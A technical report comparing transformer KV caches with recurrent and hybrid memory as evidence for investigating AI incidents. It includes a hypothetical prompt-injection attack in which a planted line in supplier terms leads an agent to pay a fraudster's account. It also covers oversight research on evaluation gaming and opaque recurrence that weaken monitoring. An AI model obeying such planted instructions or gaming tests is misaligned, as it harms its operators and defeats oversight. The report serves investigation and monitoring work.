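# Does compressed recurrent memory destroy the audit trail that a transformer's context window keeps?

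## What transformers and recurrent models keep of their input

A large language model is a neural network that processes text and predicts what comes next. Most are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. As a transformer processes text, it stores a separate entry for each piece. Recurrent models, an older design, instead fold each new piece into a memory of fixed size. They have come back into use because a memory that never grows greatly reduces the computation needed for long inputs. Several large open-weight models from 2026 (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) use both kinds of memory.

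The difference matters to people who investigate harmful decisions by AI systems, because they have to establish what the model had read and why it acted as it did. The model's memory is one place to look. Some expect the move to fixed-size memory to destroy that evidence. Others expect a small memory to be easier to examine, and others think the proper record sits outside the model in any case. All of these views rely on claims about what each kind of memory holds, so the mechanisms come first.

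### Tokens, attention and the key-value cache

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, so the model's output becomes part of its input. The context window is the sequence of tokens that the model can draw on when it produces the next one, and every model has a maximum window length. The model card for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and a maximum context of 1,048,576.

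Inside the model, the tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. For every token the layer computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The key works roughly like a label under which other tokens can find this one, the value is the content they retrieve, and the query expresses what the current token is looking for. To process token $t$, the layer scores the current query against every key so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights:

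$$z_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,i})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(z_{t,j})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. A layer runs many such operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own keys, queries and values. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical walkthrough from the developers of an open-source program for running language models, gives the example of a text that contains "cat" and later "it". Attention can link "it" directly to "cat" because "cat" still has its own key and value.

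A transformer processes each new token using the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The server that runs the model keeps them in memory, in a key-value (KV) cache, to avoid recomputing them each time. In the standard design, this cache holds one key and one value per token, per layer and per head, and it changes only by growing at the end. The key and value of the 500th token depend only on tokens 1 to 500, so later text cannot alter them. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by LMSYS, the research group behind SGLang, notes that this lets a thousand requests that begin with the same text share one physical copy of the entries for that text.

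The cache takes up a lot of memory. A layer with Kimi K3's 96 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers at two bytes per number, would need 48 KB per token by SGLang's calculation. Across 93 layers that comes to about 4.5 MB per token, or several terabytes for a million tokens. Engineers therefore compress the cache. Kimi K3's attention layers use multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector per token and layer, from which the layer computes the keys and values for all its heads. This cuts the storage more than fortyfold. Each token still has its own entry at a known position, which matters more to an investigator than the number of bytes.

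A KV cache stores vectors rather than text, and it exists to save computation. A server can delete it when a conversation ends or memory runs short, and recompute it if it still has the tokens.

### Recurrent updates

A recurrent layer keeps a state $s$ and, at each token, computes a new state from the old one and the new input $x_t$:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The layer then reads its output from $s_t$. Everything the layer keeps of the first ten thousand tokens has to be in $s_{10000}$, which is the same size as $s_1$. The designs now in use differ in the form of the state and in the rule $f$.

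State-space models use a linear rule. Their best-known example is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023:

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t$$

The layer computes the coefficients from the input. In Mamba, $A_t$ is diagonal with entries between zero and one, so each component of the state shrinks by a factor that depends on the current token. A token can therefore erase almost none of the state or most of it. The layer stores only the vector $s_t$, which has a fixed number of values per channel regardless of input length.

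Linear attention arrives at a recurrent state from the other direction, by simplifying attention. If one drops the exponential and the normalisation from the attention formula, the output is a plain sum, and a plain sum allows a regrouping:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t = M_t\, q_t$$

The bracket no longer contains the query, so the layer does not need to store the keys and values separately. It can keep a running total $M$ and add to it at each token, $M \leftarrow M + v k^\top$. The product $v k^\top$ is a matrix that associates one key with one value. With keys and values of length 128, $M$ has 128 by 128 numbers per head, whether the layer has processed ten tokens or a million. SGLang notes that this matrix has no axis for token position, so whatever the layer reads out of it mixes all the earlier writes.

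Plain addition causes trouble when the text revises something. Suppose the layer writes the value 1 under a certain key and later the value 4 under the same key. The matrix now holds both, and a query for that key returns 5. The delta rule, which the DeltaNet family of models uses, first checks what the matrix already returns for the key and then writes only the difference:

$$M \leftarrow M + \beta\,(v - M k)\,k^\top$$

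The layer computes the write strength $\beta$, which lies between zero and one, from the current token. After the write, the matrix returns $(1-\beta)$ times the old value plus $\beta$ times the new one for a key of length one. In the example, $\beta = 1$ gives 4, $\beta = 0.5$ gives 2.5, and $\beta = 0$ leaves the old value unchanged.

Gated DeltaNet adds a decay gate $\alpha$, also between zero and one, that shrinks the whole matrix before each write. Alibaba's researchers, the Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, give the complete update, which amounts to shrinking the matrix to $\bar M_t$ and then applying the delta rule to the result:

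$$\bar M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = \bar M_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - \bar M_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

They assign the two gates different jobs: $\alpha$ controls how long the existing contents last in general, and the delta term edits one association at a time. Each step therefore multiplies the old matrix by $\alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and adds the new write. Unrolling the recurrence over the whole input shows what the matrix contains at any moment:

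$$M_t = \sum_{s \le t} \beta_s\, v_s k_s^\top \prod_{u=s+1}^{t} \alpha_u\,(I - \beta_u k_u k_u^\top)$$

Each earlier token contributes a term to this sum, and every token after it has modified that term. The layer stores only the total.

The delta rule can also be read as a step of gradient descent, and test-time training grows out of this reading. *Kimi K3* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, explains the connection. The loss is half the squared error between $v$ and the matrix's output for $k$, that is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert M k - v \rVert^2$. Its gradient with respect to $M$ is $(Mk - v)\,k^\top$, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\beta$ is exactly the delta rule. Linear attention is also a gradient step, but on the loss $-\langle M k, v\rangle$, which has no minimum, so its matrix can grow without limit. The memory of such a layer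 is therefore a one-layer neural network that trains while the model runs. Researchers call weights of this kind fast weights, because they change during use while the rest of the model's weights stay fixed after training.

Once the memory is a network, nothing restricts it to one layer. In test-time training the memory is a small network $M_W$ with weights $W$, and each update is a gradient step:

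$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W\, \ell\big(M_W(k_t),\, v_t\big), \qquad y_t = M_{W_t}(q_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla_W$ is the gradient at the old weights $W_{t-1}$. The layer stores $W$, whose size depends on the network the designers chose and not on the input. Anyone who wants to take the memory apart later can write the state of linear attention or the delta rule as a sum with one term per token. No such sum exists for a deeper memory network, because each gradient depends nonlinearly on the weights that earlier tokens produced.

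Some models fall between the fixed-size and growing memories in these equations. *Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the input into segments, saves the recurrent memory at the end of each one, and lets later tokens read the saved copies as well as the current memory. A single segment gives an ordinary recurrent model, while one segment per token gives one saved memory per token, a case the paper compares to attention. A designer can choose any number of segments in between, and the storage grows with that number.

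### Hybrid models

A recurrent state of fixed size cannot give exact access to every earlier token, so most developers who use recurrent layers at scale keep some attention layers. In these hybrid models, some layers fill a KV cache and others update a state. Sebastian Raschka, in *Hybrid attention*, a survey entry for practitioners, finds the ratio of the two kinds of layer more informative than the label "hybrid". In the models most relevant to this report, the ratio is three to one.

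Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeats a group of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The Qwen model card for the largest version, with 397 billion parameters, lists 60 layers in 15 groups, and the 35-billion version has 40 layers in 10 groups. Kimi K3 follows the same pattern with 23 groups and one extra attention layer at the end, for a total of 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers. Its recurrent layers, sometimes described as Gated DeltaNet, use an extension of it that Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole matrix of a head by one number $\alpha$, while Kimi Delta Attention has a separate decay factor for each of the 128 channels of the key.

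The three-to-one ratio of recurrent to attention layers comes from experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training such models, reports that an even split uses too much memory on the KV cache, that a ratio of seven to one loses recall, and that three teams arrived at three to one independently. In the same work, removing the recurrent layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers raised it by a factor of about 82. This comparison somewhat overstates the recurrent layers' importance, since there are three times as many of them, but it does show that they do more than supplement the attention layers.

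The Qwen Team compared three versions of a 28-layer model, each with 25 billion parameters. One used attention in every layer. The other two kept attention in a quarter of the layers and filled the rest, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with attention over only the last 128 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the all-attention version on eight of nine benchmarks and averaged 53.8% against 49.9%. The benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code on mostly short questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the models recall long documents. The team reports that the periodic attention layers are "particularly important for long-context performance".

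The model cards give enough detail to calculate the size of both memories. LMSYS reports that each head in Kimi K3's recurrent layers holds a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, which takes 64 KB at four bytes each. With 96 heads in each of 69 layers, this makes about 109 million numbers, or 434 MB. Split across eight GPUs, that is 54 MB per GPU, which matches the figure LMSYS gives for each request. Qwen3.5's card does not give the size of its recurrent state, but it lists 64 value heads of dimension 128. If each head has its own 128 by 128 matrix, the 45 recurrent layers hold about 47 million numbers. Together AI, a company that hosts the model, lists two key-value heads of dimension 256 for each attention layer. Counting both keys and values, this gives 15,360 numbers per token across the 15 attention layers.

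| | Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers | 45 | 69 |
| Attention layers | 15 | 24 |
| Recurrent state, at four bytes per number | about 190 MB | about 434 MB |
| KV cache per token, at two bytes per number for Qwen3.5 | about 31 KB | about 27 KB |
| KV cache after 100,000 tokens | about 3.1 GB | about 2.7 GB |

For short inputs, the recurrent state is larger than the KV cache. The cache becomes larger after roughly 6,000 tokens in Qwen3.5 and roughly 16,000 in Kimi K3. At K3's full context of a million tokens, the cache takes about 28 GB, while the state still takes 434 MB. The recurrent layers also keep small buffers of the last few tokens' inputs to a short convolution, which blends neighbouring tokens before the layer writes to its state.

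In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from August 2026, the Qwen Team kept the three-to-one layout but replaced full attention with sparse attention in the later part of pre-training. A small indexer scores blocks of earlier tokens, and each new token attends only to the highest-scoring blocks, up to a fixed limit, and to the most recent tokens that do not yet fill a block. The layer's cache can therefore hold entries that a given step of computation does not read.

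### Three questions for an investigator

An audit trail, for a language model, is the set of records from which an investigator can establish what the model read, what it could still draw on, and what influenced its output. Suppose that an AI agent, a language model that operates software on someone's behalf, works through several hundred supplier documents and then pays a forged invoice into a fraudster's account. The investigator has three things to find out:

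1. What went in? Did the agent read the forged invoice, and what exactly did the invoice contain?
2. What could the model still draw on at a given moment? When the agent issued the payment, was the invoice still available to it, in full or in part?
3. What influenced the output? Did the invoice cause the payment, or would the agent have paid that account without it?

The sequence of tokens a model processes is often longer than the conversation a user sees. It includes the operator's standing instructions, the documents and web pages that the software fetched, and the model's own earlier reasoning. In an example from Moonshot's model card, a user asks Kimi K3 for three random numbers, and the model writes five in its hidden reasoning and gives the user the first three. When the user then asks for the other two, the model should answer 215 and 222, which appear only in the reasoning. The software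 has to pass that reasoning back to the model with each new request, and an investigator who had only the visible messages could not tell where 215 came from.

The second question is harder than the first because what the model can draw on changes over time. A pure transformer can draw on the tokens that have entries in its KV cache, but the software around a model often shortens the context before the window is full. When Moonshot tested Kimi K3 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions that require web searches, it compacted the context whenever the context reached 300,000 tokens. Compacting usually means replacing older text with a summary, so the model then has the summary instead of the documents. In the invoice case, the agent may well have read the forged document in the morning and had only a one-line summary of it by the time it paid.

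In a hybrid model, the second question can have a different answer for each kind of memory. *TokenGate* (2026) saves memory by learning which prompt tokens matter little and deleting their entries from the KV cache. The paper also reports a test on a small Qwen3.5 model with 24 layers, where the method could prune the attention layers' cache token by token. It could not remove individual tokens from the Gated DeltaNet layers up to the point where it makes its selection, because the state there is one matrix that summarises all the tokens together. Those layers therefore kept working from a state built over the full prompt. After the pruning, a deleted token had no entry left in any attention layer, but the early recurrent layers still carried whatever effect it had had on them.

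The third question is about causes, and neither a complete list of inputs nor a complete copy of the memory settles it. The forged invoice can be in the KV cache, word for word, and have played no part in the payment, for instance because the agent took the account number from an e-mail that quoted it. The most direct test is to run the same model on the same input without the invoice and check whether the payment changes. This requires the exact input, the exact model and a way to run it again. The model's internal values can give a partial answer. In an attention layer, the weights $a_{t,i}$ show how strongly each head drew on each earlier token at a given step. For a layer with the delta rule, the unrolled sum similarly divides a single read into one contribution per token, but computing those contributions requires the keys, values and gates of every step, which the state does not contain.

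## The case that recurrent memory destroys the record

Those who expect fixed-size memory to destroy evidence can put their case in four steps:

1. A transformer stores an entry for every token it reads. It selects what matters late, when a later token queries those entries.
2. A recurrent model has a state of fixed size. It has to select early, as each token arrives, and what it writes later overwrites what it wrote before.
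3. Two different input histories can therefore leave the model in exactly the same state.
4. No later inspection of that state can establish which of the two histories took place.

If this is right, an investigator who has only a recurrent model's state may be unable to find out what the model read, however good the tools for examining that state become.

Supporters of recurrent models accept this description of the two memories. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) of Google DeepMind write that a transformer keeps its whole history and often selects the relevant data only when it needs them, while a recurrent network filters information into a bottleneck as it arrives. They want more recurrence because they think transformers are bad at tracking a changing situation.

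One of their examples is a game in which one player thinks of a number and the other narrows it down by guessing. The guesser needs to know only which range is still open. "Above 50, then below 60" leaves the same range as "below 60, then above 50" and many longer exchanges, so an efficient memory would keep the range and drop the rest. Merging histories this way is part of what makes a compact state useful, but it also means that no one can later tell from the range which guesses the player made.

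### Why histories have to merge

A state of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ different values. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ different sequences of $n$ tokens, and for a given model and starting state, each sequence leads to one final state. Once there are more sequences than states, at least two sequences must end in the same one:

$$V^n > 2^B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \frac{B}{\log_2 V}$$

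A 16-bit state, for example, has 65,536 possible values. Kimi K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so some different tokens would lead to the same state after a single step.

Better tools cannot separate two histories that have merged. Any inspection, whether by a person or by another neural network, computes some function of the state, and equal states give equal results. The same point holds for probabilities. If histories $h$ and $h'$ both lead to the state $s$, then

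$$\frac{P(h \mid s)}{P(h' \mid s)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(h')}$$

If $h$ and $h'$ lead to the same state, an investigator who thought $h$ twice as likely as $h'$ before examining that state should still think so afterwards. The state still has some value as evidence because it can rule out all the histories that lead to a different state.

The proof covers every recurrent model, but it says little about large models at realistic lengths. Kimi K3's recurrent state holds roughly 3.5 billion bits, and a token from its vocabulary carries at most 17.3 bits. The proof therefore guarantees that some different histories end in the same state only beyond about 200 million tokens, some 190 times the length of a full context. A single recurrent layer has room for 2.9 million tokens, which is still more than a full context. A single head has only 64 KB, so its limit is about 30,000 tokens, well below the context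 length.

So if a state like K3's loses text, the cause has to be the update rule and what the model has learned to write and erase, not lack of space. Training rewards predicting the next token, which seldom requires an exact copy of everything the model has read.

### A worked example

The delta rule shows the loss in a memory small enough to compute by hand. Take keys and values of two numbers each, an empty matrix $M$, and a write strength of $\beta = 1$. The layer first writes the value $(3,1)$ under the key $k = (1,0)$:

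$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Next comes the value $(0,2)$ under the same key. The matrix currently returns $(3,1)$ for that key, so the layer writes the difference, $(0,2) - (3,1) = (-3,1)$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

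Now suppose the first value had been $(5,5)$. The layer would have written the difference $(-5,-3)$, and the matrix would have ended in the same place:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -5 & 0 \\ -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The final matrix does not depend on the first value. Plain linear attention keeps a running total, so it can tell $(3,1)$ from $(5,5)$ here, but it cannot recover the order of the writes or distinguish this pair of values from any other pair with the same sum. A KV cache has an entry for each write. The table shows what each memory holds under the key $(1,0)$ after three different histories.

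| | (3,1), then (0,2) | (5,5), then (0,2) | (0,2), then (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule with β = 1 | (0,2) | (0,2) | (3,1) |
| Linear attention | (3,3) | (5,7) | (3,3) |
| KV cache | (3,1) and (0,2) | (5,5) and (0,2) | (0,2) and (3,1) |

An attention layer also mixes values when it reads them. Both keys in the cache match the query $(1,0)$ equally well, so after the first history the layer would return the average of their values, $(1.5, 1.5)$. But the mixing affects only the output, and the two entries stay unchanged in the cache, where they can be read later.

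The example erases more than most real updates do, because it requires a full-strength write under an identical key. With $\beta = 0.9$ for the second write, the matrix would return different values for the two histories, $(0.3, 1.9)$ after the first and $(0.5, 2.3)$ after the second. An investigator still could not recover the original values from the stored value alone, because it blends two unknowns. For example, writing $(12,1)$ and then $(-1,2)$ would also produce $(0.3, 1.9)$. Each further write of this strength under the same key shrinks the remainder of the first value tenfold, and after eight of them it is below the precision of a 32-bit number.

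Writing under a key at right angles to the earlier ones does not cause this damage. If the second value had been written under the key $(0,1)$, it would have gone into the other column of the matrix and left the first value intact. A head with keys of 128 numbers has room for 128 keys at right angles to one another, and any further key must overlap with some of them. The algebra shows that trained layers can erase text in this way, but measuring how often they do requires experiments.

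A model can also keep traces of what it read in more than one head. Kimi K3 has 6,624 recurrent heads, each with its own keys, values and gates, and every token passes through all of them. A value that one head has overwritten may survive in another, or in upper layers that received what the lower layers read out before the value was overwritten. Two histories merge in the model as a whole only if they produce the same state matrix in every head.

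Two different histories can leave a hybrid model with the same memory only if their KV caches also match, and different histories normally produce different caches. The argument that histories can end in the same recurrent state therefore applies to the recurrent layers, which are three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3. It extends to the whole memory only if the model is purely recurrent, or if the software has removed the cache entries, as it does when it compacts the context or prunes tokens.

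### An incident with only the final state

Suppose the agent that pays supplier invoices runs on a purely recurrent model with a state as large as Kimi K3's. Over one working day it processes 200,000 tokens. Around token 40,000, a supplier's delivery terms contain a planted line telling the agent to send all future payments to a new account. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent will read. At token 45,000 the agent makes a payment to that account, then does other work until the evening. Nobody has kept the documents or a log, so the company can give the investigator only a 434 MB file containing the state after token 200,000.

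The investigator cannot establish from this file what the agent read. She could load the state into the model and ask what the terms of delivery said. The model would probably answer, but she would have nothing to check the answer against. If the answer includes the fraudster's account number, the number may have come from the planted line or from the agent's own text when it made the payment, which went through the same state. If the model shows no sign of the planted line, the agent may never have read such a line, or its later writes to the state may have erased it.

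She does have an answer, of a sort, to what the model could still draw on, but for the wrong moment. The file contains everything that the model carried forward at token 200,000, although not in a form that she can read. The payment happened 155,000 tokens earlier. To get back to that moment she would have to run the updates in reverse. Writing $\alpha$ for the decay gate, and taking keys of length one, a single Gated DeltaNet step reversed is

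$$M_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\,\big(M_t - \beta_t v_t k_t^\top\big)\Big(I + \frac{\beta_t}{1-\beta_t}\,k_t k_t^\top\Big)$$

This requires the key, the value and both gates for each of the 155,000 tokens, and the state stores none of them separately. At $\beta = 1$ the formula divides by zero, which corresponds to the overwriting in the worked example.

She also cannot determine what caused the payment, because she has no documents on which to rerun the agent without the planted line. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into system-related factors such as training data, contextual ones such as prompt injection, and cognitive ones such as a misunderstood request. Each calls for a different remedy. Screening incoming documents would help if an attacker planted the line, but not if the agent misread its employer's instructions. With only the final state,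 she cannot tell which happened. The paper lists activity logs first among the things investigators need.

Now suppose the agent runs on a hybrid model with attention layers like Kimi K3's, and the company also saves the KV cache. After 200,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 5.4 GB and has an entry in each attention layer for every token of the planted line. She may or may not be able to turn those vectors back into text. But because later tokens never alter earlier entries, she can delete everything after token 45,000 and get exactly the cache the attention layers used when the agent paid, as long as the software didn't compact the context in between. She can't recover earlier versions of the recurrent state this way, because it holds only the latest one.

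She cannot establish the cause from the cache alone either. Deleting the planted line's entries would not reproduce a run without the line, because later entries were computed with the line already in context. She would still need the text and a second run.

The same loss can occur without any recurrent layer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the memory that agents keep between tasks, finds 88 works that deal with audit and calls the treatment shallow. It concludes that if a system did not record which entries led to an action, an auditor can inspect only the current value of the memory, not how the action came about. Much of that memory is ordinary text in files and databases. An agent that replaces "pay account A" with "pay account B" in its notes overwrites the old instruction, much as the delta rule overwrites an old value in a matrix.

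### Who holds the worry, and how strongly

The most prominent institution to connect memory design with incident investigation is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its May 2026 paper *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, along with a literature review and the team's own analysis. It concludes chiefly that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Memory architectures are one of the five sources of evidence it examines, alongside a model's behaviour, written reasoning, internal activations and training for honesty.

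Their claims about memory are more cautious than that conclusion. Current systems store memories and communicate with one another in text, which helps oversight. Future systems might store memories in less interpretable formats, such as vectors, and might keep updating their weights between sessions, and these changes "could undermine oversight". They write that evaluation gaming, where a model recognises a test and behaves differently, is already threatening the validity of some audits, whereas they treat memory as a risk to prepare for. Their judgements of likelihood and severity apply only to the period before AI systems fully automate AI research.

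Their concern overlaps with the claim about recurrent states, but the two differ in ways that matter to an investigator. Recurrent states like those in Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3 are built from tokens, so everything that entered them was once text that the software around the model had access to. The state normally resets with each new conversation. A vector memory, in which a system saves its notes as lists of numbers, can contain material that never existed as text, so no log of tokens would include it. Weight updates between sessions change the model itself, so a payment in June may depend on a document that the system processed for somebody else in March.

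In a model with test-time training, fast weights are a recurrent state like any other if the model resets them at the start of each conversation, but they become the continuing weight updates that AISI describes if the operator carries them over. The counting proof also starts to matter in practice when they are carried over. In a memory the size of Kimi K3's state, histories must merge after about 200 million tokens. One conversation can't get that long, but a service with many users could quickly reach that total, which is only about 190 conversations of maximum length.

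In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the AI safety group Redwood Research expects that architectures with "opaque recurrence" could rapidly make models much harder to monitor, mainly because a model could reason at length without writing its reasoning down. Losing the input record is a separate problem, but one of Redwood's requests does concern memory. It wants AI companies to disclose whether agents store shared memories as internal vectors, and whether agents receive parts of one another's KV cache. Sharing a KV cache can leave a gap in an agent's record even though the cache holds one vector per token and layer, in order, because the receiving agent's own token log will not contain the text behind those vectors.

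According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute's experts disagree on whether architectures that reason entirely in internal states will take over. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported results from AISI's tests of frontier models before release in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Because they measured whether an overseer can catch an agent that does something undesirable, the finding supports the broad worry about oversight but is at best indirect evidence about recurrent states.

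The May publication also advises developers to preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and to keep logs sufficient to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. In a post introducing the work, Taylor lists incident response, logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas he would most like researchers to take up. The advice on logs applies to any architecture, and the investigator in the invoice case would have needed such logs whichever kind of model her agent ran on.

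## The case that a bounded state is easier to inspect

The investigator could not tell from the 434 MB file what her agent had read. Someone who wants to know what a model may do next, rather than how it got there, might still prefer a fixed-size memory to one that grows with every document.

### Everything has to pass through the state

After token $t$, a purely recurrent model computes its later outputs from the state $s_t$ and the tokens that arrive afterwards. For any later token $u$,

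$$P(x_{u+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_u) = F(s_t,\, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_u)$$

The trained weights determine $F$ and are the same in every conversation. The tokens before $t+1$ do not appear on the right-hand side, so they can influence the future only through $s_t$. *PACE* (2026), a paper on compressing recurrent states to four bits per number, likewise describes the state as holding the whole past.

When two histories lead to the same state, an investigator can't tell from that state which one occurred. This doesn't hinder an inspector who wants to know what the model might do next, because the model will behave identically after both. Suppose the company had saved the agent's state just before the payment at token 45,000. The planted line could affect that payment only through the saved file, so an inspector who had examined the whole file would have nowhere else in the model to look. The same is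 true of an instruction that lies dormant until a later document triggers it.

"The whole file" has to mean every part of the state. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) point out in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* that each block of a Mamba model has two state tensors, because it too keeps a convolution buffer. An inspector who saved only the main state would miss any information carried in the buffer. Notes that an agent writes to a file and reads back later can also carry information, but they come back as tokens, which the software around the model can record.

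A transformer's later outputs also depend on earlier tokens only through a bottleneck, the KV cache, so inspecting the whole cache covers everything those outputs can use from earlier tokens. But the two memories differ in size. If all 93 layers of Kimi K3 were recurrent, the state would take about 585 MB at any length. If all 93 were attention layers with K3's compressed entries, the cache would take about 105 KB per token, or 110 GB at the full context of a million tokens. The cache would be smaller only for inputs shorter than about 5,600 tokens.

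The saving also depends on how often a monitor inspects the memory. A monitor that checks a KV cache after every token has to read only the newest 105 KB each time. A recurrent state can change everywhere at each token, so the same monitor would have to reread all 585 MB. A bounded state takes less work to inspect at a few chosen moments, such as before each payment. Checking cache entries one at a time can also miss a problem, because the model may combine several harmless-looking entries into something harmful.

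A hybrid model loses most of the inspection advantage of a bounded state. At Kimi K3's full context, the recurrent state makes up about 1.5% of what an inspector would have to cover, and the KV cache makes up the rest. The argument applies in full only to purely recurrent models, and Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are both hybrids.

### Covering every number or listing every value

An inspector can examine every number in a state, even one as large as Kimi K3's, because a program can read 109 million numbers in seconds. But to guarantee that no input leads to a forbidden action, she would have to list every value the state can take and check what the model would do in each case. That is infeasible, because a single one of K3's recurrent heads has $2^{524288}$ possible values, a number with about 158,000 digits. Even at four bits per number, the count of possible values would have almost 20,000 digits.

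Most of the values a bounded state could take never occur, and many of the others may lead to the same behaviour. If the values fall into a small number of groups, an inspector can list the groups. Researchers did this for small recurrent networks before the current models existed.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) aimed to replace networks that accept or reject strings of symbols with finite automata. A finite automaton has a short list of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. Their method uses a known learning algorithm that proposes an automaton and improves it with each counterexample. To find counterexamples, they divide the network's state space into regions, starting with a single region, and compare the proposed automaton with this rough map of the network. Where the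 two disagree about a string, they run the string through the network. If the automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample, and if the map is wrong, they split a region.

The researchers trained nine networks, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500, on random languages that a ten-state automaton can describe. With a 30-second limit, the method extracted automata with 10 or 11 states from eight of the networks and one with 155 states from the ninth. The automata agreed with their networks on more than 99% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which splits each dimension of the state in two, produces $2^{50}$ cells for the smallest of these networks. The researchers stopped it after 1,000 seconds, by which time it had often listed more than 60,000 states.

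The extraction also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but Weiss and colleagues found within seconds that it accepted "25.net" as an address. They could not finish extracting an automaton from it, however. After 178 seconds the method produced one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement timed out.

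Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did something similar for networks that play games. They inserted a bottleneck that forces the trained network's memory through a few units, each of which can only be −1, 0 or 1. They then recorded which combinations occurred during play and merged the ones that behaved alike. A perfect policy for Pong needed three memory states and ten kinds of observation. In some other Atari games the network made no meaningful use of its memory, and in others it ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of moves. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the same bottleneck to turn recurrent policies into finite-state controllers. One example has three such units, and so at most 27 memory values.

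These results depend on the network having few effective states. A language model has to continue two contracts differently if they name different sums, and it can tell an enormous number of contracts apart. The network for e-mail addresses, with an alphabet of 38 characters, was already too complicated for extraction. Anyone who inspects a language model's state has to examine its components and find out what they mean.

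### A planning network with 96 channels

The most complete account of a recurrent memory among these studies is of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable and the player has to plan ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation of the network's plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance.

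A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan in individual components of the memory. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each of which is a map with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found parts of the plan in 59 of them. A typical one stands for a direction, and a high number on a square means a box on that square will later move in that direction. Another 16 channels represent the next move or the positions of targets, boxes and the player. The researchers found no pattern in the remaining 21.

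They tested the labels by erasing what the channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To allow for the difference in number, they also erased 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. They also edited the channels that represent box and player movements to make the network choose a different move, and succeeded 88.1% of the time. An automatic labelling method gave consistent results on four networks they had trained separately.

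This is close to what an investigator would want from a language model's memory, since she could read what the network was about to do and change it. But even here, more than a fifth of the channels remained unexplained after people had looked at each one. The 96 maps contain 9,600 numbers on the ten-by-ten boards used in training, and Kimi K3's recurrent state contains more than 11,000 times as many.

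### Reading the state of a language model

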